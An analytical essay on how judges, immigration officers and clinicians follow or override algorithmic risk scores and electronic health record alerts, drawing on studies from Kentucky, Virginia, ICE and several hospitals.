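After an arrest, a judge sets the conditions for releasing the defendant before trial, often including money bail. In Kentucky, a court employee called a pretrial officer interviews the defendant, calculates a risk score and usually phones the judge, who decides within a few minutes. A state law that took effect in June 2011 required judges to consider the score and recommended release without money bail for every defendant with a low or moderate score. Judges who disagreed had to give a reason, but *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) reports that a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk", were enough.

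The legal scholar Megan Stevenson followed 1,030,732 Kentucky cases from 2009 to 2016 in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). When the law took effect in 2011, release without cash bail jumped from 35% to 57% for low-risk defendants and from 21% to 34% for defendants overall. It then began to decline. A new tool in 2013 brought a smaller rise, but by January 2016 more than half of the 2011 gain had disappeared. Judges initially rejected the recommendation for 43% of low-risk defendants, and that rate gradually rose.

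The jump is much easier to explain than the decline. Release rates changed abruptly when the law took effect, and little else is likely to have changed so much then. But the mix of arrests, the judges on the bench and the politics of crime could all have shifted over the next four and a half years, and Stevenson cautions that the causes of such slow trends are hard to identify. In the study's abstract, she describes judges as having returned to their previous habits, which is a fair description of the pattern but doesn't explain it.

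According to Albright, judges had been releasing only 32% of defendants without money bail, while the law recommended it for the roughly 90% who had low or moderate scores. The state set the cutoff at 14 points on a 24-point scale, but a cutoff of 4 would have matched what judges were already doing. The legislature was therefore asking judges to be far more lenient than they had chosen to be, which makes a drift back towards old practice less surprising than if the tool had changed only which defendants were released and not how many.

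It is also unclear whether the drift made decisions worse. Stevenson found that the 2011 law only slightly increased the share of defendants who actually got out of jail, and that missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose. Whether someone regrets the return to cash bail may therefore depend on whether they care more about the harm of jailing people before trial or about crime.

In Texas the effect faded much faster. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025) studied a large county that introduced a bail risk assessment overnight, which let them compare defendants who arrived just before the change with those who arrived just after. Judges granted release without money 6.5% more often, and pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, but neither effect lasted beyond two months. Judges probably couldn't have learned much about the tool's accuracy in that time, since many of the defendants they released in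 the first weeks would still have been awaiting trial. It is more likely that the effects faded because the attention that came with a new procedure wore off.

### Virginia's diversion label

Virginia used a risk score in sentencing. The state abolished parole in 1994 and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free up prison beds, it set a goal of keeping 25% of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison. A sentencing commission built the score to identify these offenders and launched it statewide in July 2002. The score adds up points for age, gender, employment, marital status, criminal record and a few other items. If someone convicted of a drug, theft or fraud offence scored below a cutoff, the front of the judge's worksheet had a ticked box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". This alternative, usually called diversion, meant probation, or a short jail term for someone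 who would otherwise go to prison.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*) found that judges followed the recommendation to divert in 44% of cases and overrode it in 56%. As at the Allegheny hotline, some of this agreement would have occurred without the tool, since judges also diverted 16% of the defendants who scored above the cutoff and had no recommendation.

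To isolate the influence of the box, Stevenson and Doleac used a method called regression discontinuity. Two defendants whose scores fall a point either side of the cutoff are nearly alike, but only one of them gets a tick. The method fits one line to the sentences of people below the cutoff and another to the sentences of people above it. Higher-scoring defendants tend to get longer sentences anyway, and the slopes of the lines account for that. The gap between the two lines at the cutoff is the effect of the tick:

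sentence = starting level + slope × risk score + jump if above the cutoff + characteristics of the case

The slope can differ on each side of the cutoff. The method would fail if the officials who filled in the worksheets manipulated the points to get certain defendants below the cutoff, because defendants on either side would then differ in ways the score doesn't measure. Stevenson and Doleac looked for sudden changes at the cutoff in age, race, gender, offence and prior convictions, and found none.

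In the tool's first two years, fiscal 2003 and 2004, defendants just above the cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison than those just below it, and their sentences were about 23% longer. Across overlapping two-year periods, the gap in sentence length was largest in the first, had already shrunk in fiscal 2004 and 2005, and was statistically indistinguishable from zero in most later periods. Between the 1998 pilot and 2017, the share of low-risk defendants whom judges diverted also fell, from 45–50% in the earlier years to 35–40% in the later ones, so the override rate rose from roughly 50–55% to 60–65%.

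The decline in the jump is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the first estimate was itself imprecise. Stevenson and Doleac (2023), in their *Online Appendix* to the later journal article, put the jump for fiscal 2003 and 2004 at 1.75 months, with a standard error of 0.81, in a sample of 9,404 defendants. The plausible range is therefore about 0.2 to 3.3 months. If the jump later halved and the precision stayed the same, the range would be about −0.7 to 2.5 months. That includes zero, but the new estimate would also be statistically indistinguishable from the original 1.75. Failing to rule out zero therefore wouldn't show that judges had stopped paying attention to the scores.

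The first drop in the tool's measured influence also coincided with a change in the cutoff. The two fiscal years with the largest jump ended on June 30, 2004, and the commission raised the cutoff by three points the next day. From then on, the method compared defendants with somewhat higher scores, for whom judges may have been less willing to accept the label. The change may have made no difference, and Stevenson and Doleac say it affected too few defendants for them to evaluate its impact.

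The evidence from the long fall in diversion has a similar weakness. The legislature wanted the low-risk label to cover the 25% of defendants with the lowest risk, but Garrett and Monahan's *Judging Risk* reports that 46% of eligible offenders scored as low risk in 2016. The commission had also replaced the instrument in 2013. If the label spread to people whom judges had always been reluctant to divert, that change alone would have lowered the diversion rate.

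The published version of the study also puts less emphasis on the decline. The 2019 abstract of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* stated that judges appeared to use the scores less over time. In the journal version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) leave this out of the abstract and focus on judges' systematic departures from the recommendations, which they interpret as a sign that the judges had other objectives. The appendix tests the main results in many ways but doesn't test the decline. The evidence for the label's early effect is therefore stronger than the evidence that the effect disappeared, although two imperfect measures and the similar pattern in Kentucky make some fading likely.

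### Why judges may have gone back to their own judgment

Stevenson and Doleac offer two explanations for the timing. The tool may have been most noticeable when it was new and training sessions reminded judges to use it, or judges may have tried it and found it unhelpful.

Novelty fits the timing best because it explains why the largest effects came at the start in all three states, and why Kentucky saw a second, smaller rise when it switched tools in 2013. But the Kentucky rise could have other causes, such as an improvement in the tool. An organisation could test the idea cheaply by repeating the training in only some courthouses. If adherence recovered only where the training was repeated, fading attention would be the likely cause of the decline.

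Judges had reason to find the Virginia tool unhelpful. According to the *Online Appendix*, if one defendant who reoffended and one who didn't were picked at random, the reoffender would have the higher score about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Stevenson and Doleac built a more sophisticated model with more data, but it reached only 59%, so the tool was weak mainly because reoffending is hard to predict among people with fairly similar records. One judge dismissed the scores, telling Garrett and Monahan, "I also don't go to psychics." In a survey that the 2019 paper cites, only half of Virginia's judges said they always or almost always considered the score.

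But judges can't have learned from outcomes that the score was useless in the time available. The tool predicts whether someone will get a new felony conviction within three years of returning to the community. Among comparable defendants sentenced just before the launch, about 12% had a new conviction within three years of sentencing, but only 4% had one within the first year. By the summer of 2004, when the jump began to shrink, judges had seen hardly any of the convictions that the score was meant to predict. If they decided within two years that the score was useless, it was probably because it added little to what they could already read in the file. A judge would need only a few dozen cases to notice that, and an experienced judge might notice it in the first week.

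Another possibility is that judges understood the score but disagreed with its purpose. Being under 30 added 13 points to a defendant's score, while five or more previous spells in jail or prison added only 9. Young people do reoffend more, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. The *Online Appendix* finds that defendants under 23 received sentences about a quarter shorter than older defendants with the same risk score and the same recommended sentence under the guidelines. In the 2019 analysis, judges were also 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert those under 23, whether or not the worksheet recommended it.

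Judges made these overrides on principle, so a catch rate is a misleading way to judge them. A judge who spares a 20-year-old with a high score may agree that the risk is high. But not all the departures were lenient. Black defendants received sentences about 12% longer than other defendants with the same score and recommended sentence, even when they had the same judge. The 2019 paper also compared judges' departures with a second risk prediction and found no sign that judges were correcting the tool's mistakes. This check was limited because the second prediction came from much the same records as the first and would miss anything a judge noticed in the courtroom.

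Simulations in the *Online Appendix* estimate the effects of the overrides. If judges had kept every low-risk defendant out of jail and prison, the incarceration rate among eligible defendants would have fallen by about 19 percentage points. If they had instead given a 12-month jail term to the low-risk defendants bound for prison, it would have fallen by about 7. But in the first simulation, the probability of incarceration for defendants under 23 would have risen by 12 points relative to older ones. Whether judges were right to override depends largely on how one weighs the lower incarceration rate against the relative increase for younger defendants.

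Judges' leniency towards young defendants explains why the override rate was high, but it doesn't readily explain why the rate rose. Judges were lenient towards the young before the tool existed and presumably remained so. For leniency to produce a trend, something else has to change, such as the age of defendants or judges' awareness of how heavily the score counts youth. The same is true of most differences in values, which determine the override rate from the start but don't by themselves make it change over time.

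### Blame for visible mistakes

Everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a serious crime, but nobody finds out when a judge jails someone who would have done no harm. Stevenson and Doleac's *Roadblock to Reform*, a report for the American Constitution Society (2018), notes that 29 states elect their trial judges and that two, including Virginia, leave appointment and reappointment to the legislature. Judges in these states have good reason to avoid looking soft on crime, and a recommendation can protect them by shifting some of the blame.

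Albright turns this idea into a simple model of bail. The judge demands money when

chance of a crime or missed court date if released × blame for it > chance that bail keeps the defendant in jail × cost of jailing

Suppose that bail keeps half of defendants in jail, and that the harm to the judge is 10 units for jailing someone and 50 for being blamed for a bad release. Setting bail then has an expected harm of 5 units, so the judge releases anyone whose chance of misconduct is below 10%. If an official recommendation to release cuts the harm from blame to 25, the judge releases anyone below 20%, even though the judge's opinion of the defendant hasn't changed.

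Kentucky provided an unusually good test of this model because judges already heard each defendant's risk level before June 2011, when the law added a recommendation but no new information about risk. If judges cared only about information, their decisions should not have changed. Albright examined about 131,000 bail decisions made between March 2011 and June 2013, while the scoring method stayed the same. She compared the change for low- and moderate-risk defendants with the change for high-risk defendants, who had no recommendation. Release without money bail rose by 10 to 15 percentage points more in the first group than in the second. Among defendants just under the line between moderate and high risk, it rose by about half.

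So the recommendation itself changed decisions, but it is less certain that it did so by reducing blame. Judges might have followed it because the legislature had made its wishes clear, or because it gave them an easy default for a decision they had to make in minutes. Albright presents the results as consistent with protection from blame and adds that judges with more Black defendants in their areas responded less, perhaps because the recommendation protected them less from political criticism there. Local politics could also produce that difference in other ways.

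Virginia's separate risk tool for sex offenders could only make the guidelines harsher, by raising the maximum recommended sentence by 50%, 100% or 300% for defendants with high scores. Yet after the state introduced it in 2001, sentences for rape fell by about 24% compared with those for offences that had no risk tool. Sentences rose for people just above the lowest of the three cutoffs, so the overall fall must have come from greater leniency towards people with low scores. The scores did not include the probability of reoffending, so it is unlikely that judges had simply learned that these defendants were less dangerous than they had thought. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that a low score made them more comfortable with a lenient sentence, because they could point to it as a second opinion if the person reoffended.

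Fear of blame explains well why recommendations influence judges, but it doesn't explain as well why that influence fades. A recommendation should offer as much protection from blame in its fifth year as in its first. That protection might weaken if the public blames the legislature for the first releases under a new law but individual judges for later ones, or if one notorious crime shows judges that the recommendation won't shield them. Albright's data, which end in June 2013, can't show whether either happened.

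### When an override needs a reason

Virginia's judges have followed another set of recommendations much more steadily. Since the 1980s the state has had voluntary guidelines that give a range of sentences for each felony case. A judge who goes outside the range has to justify it in writing. The worksheets go to the sentencing commission, which publishes the statewide compliance rate every year. In 2009 compliance became a formal part of the evaluation for judges seeking reappointment. According to the 2019 paper, compliance had stayed near 80% since fiscal 2000, with departures split evenly between harsher and milder sentences.

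Judges could ignore a diversion recommendation without explaining why, because once the box was ticked, both the usual jail or prison range and the alternative punishment counted as compliant. The same judges therefore departed from the guidelines about 20% of the time but from the diversion recommendation on the same form more than half the time. The rate of departure from the guidelines was stable over two decades, while the rate for diversion recommendations seems to have risen.

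The two rates aren't really comparable, so they don't show that having to write reasons keeps people following a recommendation. A range is easier to comply with than a yes-or-no recommendation. For low-risk defendants, both diversion and imprisonment within the range count towards the 80%, so the risk tool makes compliance look higher. Prosecutors also affect the rate. Close to nine in ten felony convictions come from guilty pleas, many with a sentence that the lawyers have already negotiated with the guidelines in front of them. In these cases, the judge's compliance partly reflects what the two sides thought the judge would accept.

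Two details suggest that paperwork and career concerns don't fully explain the judges' behavior. If judges mainly feared for their jobs, compliance should have risen when the legislature began formally considering it in 2009, but it stayed near 80% before and after. Judges also had to give written reasons for diverting someone above the cutoff, but not for diverting someone below it who had the diversion label. If avoiding this paperwork was a strong motive, the label should have kept its influence for as long as the rule lasted, but its influence faded.

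Kentucky's rule suggests that requiring reasons does little when giving them takes almost no effort. Judges there had to explain overrides from the first day, yet their adherence still declined. The relevant difference from Virginia may be whether anyone reads the reasons. A state agency collects them in Virginia, whereas a Kentucky judge said a few words to a court employee who was in no position to object. A proper test would give all courts the same tool and require written reasons in some, spoken reasons in others and none in the rest. Without such a test, the contrast between Virginia's two kinds of recommendation is only suggestive.

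Requiring people to justify overrides makes every override harder, including one that corrects an obvious mistake, so the rule could lower the catch rate along with the false override rate. The 80% figure can't show which effect was larger.

### Officials who almost never override

Immigration officers in the United States have followed their risk tool far more closely than the judges followed theirs. When Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests someone, an officer enters the details into software that rates the person's danger to the public and likelihood of fleeing, then recommends detention or release. The officer and a supervisor can override the recommendation. Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention* reports that in its first year, the software made no recommendation in nearly 20% of cases, and officers overrode nearly 22%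 of its decisions. After ICE changed the algorithm in 2014, the override rate fell to 7.6%.

ICE had changed the software and kept changing it, so this may not reflect growing trust. NYCLU (2020), an analysis of agency records that the New York Civil Liberties Union filed in court, dates the next two changes to about February 2015, when the tool could no longer recommend release on bond, and about June 2017, when it could no longer recommend release at all. *Punishing with Impunity*, a law review article based on several sets of the same kind of records, also finds that the tool recommended release or bond for fewer categories of people over time.

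*Disappearance of Discretionary Detention* (2020), which uses cases from 2013 to 2019, finds that officers began to reject the tool's recommendations in February 2017, shortly after the Trump administration took office, and that ICE altered the algorithm in June to match their decisions. An analyst who looked only at the override rate would have seen it rise and then fall, and might have wrongly concluded that officers had learned to accept the software.

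*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compared decisions just before and just after June 2017, when the tool stopped recommending release for anybody. Release fell from around 10% of all decisions to around 5%. Officers followed recommendations to detain only slightly less often than before, even though the tool now recommended detention for people it would previously have recommended for release. If officers had been forming their own view of each case, they should have overridden the tool much more often after the change. Supervisors also became more likely to reverse an officer's decision to release someone against the tool's advice.

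The Intercept (2020), citing the lawsuit, reported that officers in New York overrode the tool less than 1% of the time after 2017. The same lawsuit alleged that immigration judges released about 40% of the detained people who came before them on bond. Judges see more evidence than the arresting officer and follow a different procedure, so not all of these detentions were errors that the officers should have caught. Still, a gap that wide is hard to reconcile with officers having considered each case carefully.

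Hausman contrasts the officers with criminal court judges, who overrode 57% of diversion recommendations in Virginia. Hausman knows of no setting in which judges virtually never overrode a tool's recommendation to detain, and suggests that the officers' behaviour may reflect a lack of independence. This seems right, because a Virginia judge serves an eight-year term and can ignore the recommendation without asking anyone, while an ICE officer has a supervisor who can reverse the decision the same day. But supervision doesn't always have this effect. Allegheny County's call screeners often departed from the "mandatory" label even though they needed a supervisor's approval. Whether the supervisor wants to hear objections probably matters more.

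Reported override rates in Europe are similarly low. Spanish police use VioGén, which rates the danger to women who report violence by a partner, to decide how much protection each woman gets. An external audit by the Eticas Foundation in 2022 reported that officers kept the automatic rating in about 95% of cases. Prison staff in Catalonia use RisCanvi to assess the risk that prisoners will reoffend, and the newspaper La Vanguardia reported in 2021 that they departed from it 3.2% of the time. In Poland, job centres used a computer profile from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. According to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, clerks changed the profile in only 0.58% of cases, probably partly because they lacked time, feared their superiors and believed the computer was objective.

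Each of these European figures is a single average, so none of them shows whether staff checked the ratings at first and gradually stopped, or never checked them much. The Polish explanation points towards the second possibility, because clerks who are short of time and nervous about their bosses have those problems from the first day. If so, the override rate in a bureaucracy may be low from the start, and waiting for it to fall would be a poor way to detect a loss of independent judgment.

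The direction of the overrides that do occur also fits a fear of blame. Officers using VioGén can raise a woman's risk rating but not lower it. US federal probation officers can change a person's risk category in either direction, but they also override in only a small minority of cases, and nearly always to a higher category. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen et al., 2020) found that these changes made the categories worse at predicting who would reoffend. Officers have little to lose by moving someone up, but will be held responsible if they move someone down who then commits a crime.

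## Repeated alerts and declining attention among clinicians

Doctors who dismiss nearly every warning may be acting without much thought, as may immigration officers who accept nearly every recommendation. At two Boston hospitals, clinicians overrode 83.3% of common drug-allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013. The usual explanation is alert fatigue. A more charitable one is that most of the alerts were irrelevant and clinicians had learned to recognise the irrelevant ones.

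### From order to dismissal

Hospital prescribing software compares each new order with the patient's allergy list. *Rising drug allergy alert overrides in electronic health records*, by Topaz, Seger and colleagues, describes three kinds of match that the Boston system looks for. A definite match means that the doctor has ordered a drug on the list. A probable match means that the ordered drug belongs to the same group as a listed one, as when a doctor orders the painkiller oxycodone for a patient with a recorded allergy to codeine. A possible match means that the two drugs belong to different groups that sometimes cause reactions in the same people, such as penicillins and cephalosporins.

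Any match interrupts the order with a message showing the recorded allergy, the drug ordered, the type of match and, if known, the patient's past reaction. The doctor can cancel the order or keep it. Hospital doctors in Boston who kept an order had to type a reason, but the software accepted a single letter. In US veterans' hospitals, local staff can choose which checks run and whether an override needs a reason, according to WorldVistA's *Order Checking*, a help page for the hospitals' software.

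When a clinician overrides a drug allergy alert, the entry that triggered it stays on the patient's allergy list. Many entries record side effects such as nausea, and some are wrong. But several hospital doctors told Topaz and colleagues that they didn't know their patients well enough to delete entries and that the patient's regular doctor should do it. The same alert therefore appears the next time anyone orders the drug.

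A doctor may override an alert after reading it because they know something the software doesn't take into account, such as that the patient took the drug last week without trouble. A habituated doctor would override it regardless of its content. The log records the same click for both, and their behavior differs only when a warning applies to the patient, because the first doctor stops and the habituated one continues. Baysari, Tariq and colleagues (2017), in *Alert override as a habitual behavior*, argue that when doctors see many alerts, overriding becomes a habit triggered by cues on the screen, with little conscious intention. They object to judging the quality of alerts by the override rate, since this assumes that doctors read them.

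### Ten years in two hospitals

Topaz and colleagues analysed 611,192 of the 928,962 inpatient allergy alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital and Massachusetts General Hospital from 2004 to 2013, keeping those from the most common combinations of allergy and drug. The override rate rose from 83.3% to 87.6%, so the share of alerts after which a clinician cancelled the order fell from one in six to one in eight. Much of the increase in overrides came before 2004. Earlier studies at the Brigham, which had one of the first such systems, put the override rate at about 50% in 1995 and 80% in 2002.

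Clinicians overrode 77.4% of alerts that appeared for the first time and 89.7% of repeats. Declining attention could explain the difference, but it would also appear if clinicians were perfectly attentive. A doctor who sees an alert about a real danger cancels the order and is less likely to try the same drug again. If the alert is irrelevant, the doctor overrides it, and the next order for the drug triggers the same alert, which the doctor overrides for the same reason. Repeats therefore include a disproportionate number of alerts that a clinician has already overridden, perhaps correctly.

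A growing share of repeat alerts could also have raised the yearly override rate. Even if clinicians had overridden 77.4% of first alerts and 89.7% of repeats every year, an increase in repeats from 48% to 83% of alerts would have raised the overall rate from 83.3% to 87.6%. Repeats made up about 72% of alerts over the whole decade, and their share probably grew somewhat as patients accumulated a history. Topaz and colleagues don't give the share for each year, so we can't tell how much of the rise this explains.

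Opioid painkillers set off around half of the alerts. Topaz, Seger and colleagues (2015) analysed these separately in *High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts* and found that the override rate rose from 85.1% at the start of the series to 89.7% in 2013, while opioid alerts grew from 10,500 to 55,048 a year. They knew of no major change to the software and thought that both fatigue and the national growth in opioid prescribing might have contributed. But the growing share of opioid alerts can't account for most of the overall rise. Clinicians overrode opioid alerts only five or six percentage points more often than other alerts, so even a 30-point increase in the opioid share would have added less than two points to the overall rate.

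The opioid figures also show that the override rate can rise even as clinicians heed more alerts. Clinicians cancelled roughly 1,600 opioid orders after an alert in the first year and 5,700 in 2013, more than three times as many, but they heeded a smaller share of the alerts in 2013.

The reasons clinicians typed, which were available only for the Brigham, support both explanations. In 50.9% of cases they wrote that the patient had tolerated the drug before, in 13.1% that there was no reasonable alternative, and in 3.5% that the patient reported no allergy. But 30.9% of the entries were miscellaneous, including "pain protocol" and single letters such as "a" or "D". A clinician who typed "a" was trying to dismiss the alert, but may still have read it.

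### Repetition, workload and time

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined whether clinicians' fatigue was due to overload, in which they have too much to take in at once, or desensitisation, in which they gradually pay less attention to a familiar alert. The study covered 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City from January 2010 to June 2013. They received 326,203 drug alerts and nearly 1.3 million reminders about matters such as vaccinations and cancer screening.

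Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any one reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. A clinician who accepted 20% of reminders would be expected to accept 14% with one more per visit, and about 10% with two more. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of a clinician's reminders that were repeats. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no measurable difference. These results support overload as an explanation, but they come from comparing different clinicians. Those who get many reminders tend to have sicker patients, for whom a routine screening test may reasonably have to wait. The researchers adjusted for patients' illnesses by counting diagnoses, but this is only a rough measure of how complicated a visit is.

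The study looked for desensitisation by following six newly launched reminders. Acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one, a flu-vaccine reminder for patients over 65, probably because more patients had already had the vaccine by late in the season. Overall acceptance didn't decline either. The median clinician accepted 18.6% of reminders in both 2010 and the first half of 2013.

This is decent evidence against a steady decline over those years, but weaker evidence about earlier ones. The clinics had used the same software since 2003, and a typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year. If clinicians were already used to such messages, a new one in a familiar box would not have seemed novel, so acceptance would not have fallen as the novelty wore off. Drug alerts were not a useful test because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, and the rate could hardly fall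 further.

*Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (Embi and Leonard, 2012) found that physicians responded to a smaller share of alerts over time. For 36 weeks, 178 physicians received alerts about patients who might be suitable for a clinical trial. Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials* reports that they responded to about half of the alerts at first, and that the rate then fell by 2.7% every two weeks to between 30% and 40%. Referrals to the trial fell faster than responses, according to Health Data Management's *Study*, so physicians were increasingly answering the alert without referring the patient.

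Physicians received 907 alerts in all, or about five each over roughly eight months, which is probably too few to have caused fatigue. Fading novelty is a more plausible explanation, as it was for judges with a new risk score. Physicians may also have learned that few of their patients wanted to join the trial or qualified for it.

*Characteristics and override rates of order checks* (Payne, Nichol and colleagues, 2002) found that prescribers in the Puget Sound veterans' hospital system in Washington State overrode 88% of critical drug-interaction alerts and 69% of allergy alerts in 2001. By 2006, the override rate for the interaction alerts had barely changed, at 87%, but the rate for allergy alerts had risen to 81%. Over the same five years, the share of orders that set off an allergy alert rose from 0.25% to 1.13%.

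If prescribers had grown tired of alerts in general, they should have overridden more of both the allergy and the interaction alerts. The large increase in allergy alerts is a better explanation, although the samples of interaction alerts were small (108 in 2001 and 85 in 2006), so a real change of several percentage points could have gone undetected. The increase could have worn down prescribers' attention, or the additional alerts could have been less relevant than the old ones. Prescribers heeded about 0.8 allergy alerts per 1,000 orders in 2001 and 2.1 in 2006, so they hadn't stopped responding. Ancker and colleagues also cite a systematic review that found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the percentage overridden, which is evidence against the idea that volume alone determines the rate.

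### Were clinicians right to override?

Judging whether an override was justified requires reading the patient's chart. In *A cross-sectional observational study of high override rates of drug allergy alerts*, Slight, Beeler and colleagues did this for a random sample of 250 overrides at the Brigham and 36 primary care practices, where clinicians overrode 81% of 158,023 allergy alerts between 2009 and 2011. The reviewers checked whether the chart confirmed the stated reason or, for renewed prescriptions, whether the patient had ever reacted to the drug. They judged 96% of the sampled overrides appropriate.

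Relias Media's *EHR Alerts on Opioids* describes a study of 4,581 emergency-department patients in which clinicians overrode 96.3% of opioid alerts. Fourteen patients had harmful drug reactions, and the alerts could not have prevented any of these reactions.

Results for other kinds of medication alert are less reassuring. At a 793-bed teaching hospital, clinicians overrode 73.3% of allergy, drug-interaction and duplicate-drug alerts over three years, and only about 60% of those overrides were appropriate. Fierce Healthcare's *Alert fatigue, overrides remain a safety threat* reports similar results from outpatient practices around Boston, where clinicians overrode 52% of about 157,000 alerts of various kinds, and 53% of those overrides were appropriate.

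Clinicians at the teaching hospital had a high false override rate even though 60% of their overrides were appropriate. Out of 1,000 alerts, they overrode 733, about 293 of them inappropriately, and heeded 267. Even if all 267 deserved attention, clinicians overrode 293 of the 560 alerts that did, a false override rate of 52%. The same calculation with Slight and colleagues' results gives a rate of at least 15%. Both rates could be much higher, because the reviewers examined only overrides, and some of the alerts that clinicians heeded may also have been irrelevant.

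A high rate of appropriate overrides also doesn't show that clinicians were paying attention. If 96% of alerts are irrelevant, a doctor who dismisses every one unread will be right 96% of the time. A more informative measure is whether clinicians override some alerts much less often than others. These pairs from Topaz and colleagues' lists of the most and least overridden alerts show that clinicians in Boston did. Percocet is a brand of oxycodone combined with acetaminophen.

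| Recorded allergy | Drug ordered | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Percocet | Oxycodone with acetaminophen | 37% |
| Percocet | Hydromorphone | 95% |
| Simvastatin | Simvastatin | 48% |
| Simvastatin | Rosuvastatin | 95% |
| Ibuprofen | Ibuprofen | 40% |
| Ibuprofen | Aspirin | 92% |

These are extreme cases, but they show that clinicians did not click past every alert. They evidently noticed when they had ordered the exact drug on the allergy list. The severity of the possible reaction affected their decisions much less. They overrode 83.6% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 86.9% of those about milder ones. Slight and colleagues found that hospital clinicians overrode 70.9% of alerts that warned of anaphylaxis, a potentially fatal allergic reaction.

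*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examined the 101,492 allergy alerts that prescribers at a large hospital in Birmingham, Alabama, received in 2023. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. In 70% of cases the patient had taken the drug before, and in 52% the patient had taken it after the allergy was recorded, so many of the alerts were probably false alarms.

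In the study by Masud and colleagues, prescribers overrode 98.9% of the allergy alerts about drugs the patient had already received and 98.8% of those about drugs with no record of earlier use. If prescribers were relying on the patient's history, the rates should have differed more. Some patients in the second group may have taken the drug at another hospital, which would narrow the gap, though probably not to 0.1 percentage points. The override rate was also 98.7% when the drug exactly matched the allergy and 98.5% when the past reaction was potentially life-threatening. Masud and colleagues acknowledge that prescribers may be overriding automatically. Doctors there told them informally that they often expect an alert and pick a meaningless reason for overriding it, such as the default.

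The Alabama hospital has different software and patients, so its 98.9% isn't a continuation of the Boston series. Still, the comparison suggests that irrelevance and habit are more like stages of one process than rival explanations. Clinicians first learn, correctly, that most alerts don't matter, and some then stop looking for important ones.

Wang, Goh and Yeow (2022), in *Habit and automaticity in medical alert override*, looked for habitual dismissal in the log of a single alert about urinary catheters at a hospital in Singapore. The log covered 66,049 alerts and 1,152 physicians between March 2017 and December 2018. Physicians dismissed 92% of the alerts, and 73% of all alerts disappeared within three seconds. The more often a physician had dismissed the alert, the more likely they were to dismiss it again. Habit would explain this, but three seconds may be long enough to recognise a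 familiar message and recall that the patient still needs the catheter. Physicians whose patients usually need catheters for longer would also have more past dismissals and more future ones.

Two further findings complicate the choice between fatigue and irrelevance as explanations for overrides. In the clinics Ancker and colleagues studied, nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% of drug alerts, compared with 0.2% for physicians, and the difference remained after adjustment for how ill their patients were. Nurse practitioners may have less training in pharmacology and so defer to the software more. Timing also matters. Doctors interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else. One doctor reported no fatigue because nobody there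 relied on the alerts.

### What happens when hospitals remove alerts

If irrelevant alerts are the cause, removing them should help. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital that retired irrelevant drug-interaction alerts, after which pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%. The rate could have fallen this much without the pharmacists becoming more attentive. At the old rate, they would have overridden 930 of 1,000 alerts. If the hospital had removed 500 of those 930, pharmacists who responded to the remaining alerts as before would have overridden 430 of 500, or 86%. To show that attention had recovered, the hospital would have to compare override rates for the alerts it kept, before and after the change.

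Sorting alerts by severity seems to have had a larger effect. Topaz and colleagues describe a comparison between a hospital that sorted its drug-interaction alerts into tiers and one that didn't. Clinicians overrode 66% of the most severe alerts at the hospital without tiers and none at the tiered hospital, where they couldn't proceed without cancelling one of the two drugs. The moderate alerts are a fairer test because clinicians could override them at both hospitals. They overrode 71% of these at the tiered hospital and 90% at the other, although differences besides the software could have contributed to the gap.

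One Chinese hospital had a short list of rules from the start. *A concise drug alerting rule set for Chinese hospitals* reports that between December 2013 and July 2015, about 2.7 million medication orders produced only 18,666 alerts, of which doctors overrode 15%. Many of the alerts concerned doses, which are easier to correct than a choice of drug, so the rate isn't directly comparable with Boston's. But doctors overrode 98.3% of the alerts about how much liquid to dissolve esomeprazole in, and this rule accounted for 44% of all overrides. Doctors who were used to following alerts could evidently still reject one they disagreed with, and their overrides gave the hospital a good idea of which rule to examine first.

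Other researchers have proposed much deeper cuts in the number of alerts. *Allergy alerting and overrides for opioid analogues across two health systems* (Bates, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) covers 700,493 opioid alerts, of which clinicians overrode 71.8%. Only 29.3% of the overridden alerts involved a true immune reaction. The proposed redesign would turn 46.4% of the alerts into notes that don't interrupt the order. Masud and colleagues think that hospitals could safely suppress 52% to 70% of allergy alerts because the patient has already had the drug. Their data show that patients received these drugs but don't show whether they tolerated them, and a few drugs, such as the antibiotic vancomycin, can cause a reaction in someone who has taken them before without trouble. Neither study has yet shown that clinicians would pay more attention to the remaining alerts.

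Ancker and colleagues cite a chart review of interaction alerts for the blood thinner warfarin, in which experts identified inappropriate overrides. The only factor associated with these overrides was the number of less important alerts that appeared at the same time. An irrelevant alert may therefore do harm even when the clinician is right to override it, by making the clinician more likely to miss an important alert shown with it.

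### High override rates without independent judgment

A clinician who heeds an alert has to start the order again, so overriding it is easier. A high override rate can therefore reflect as little scrutiny as a low rate does in settings where accepting the advice is easier.

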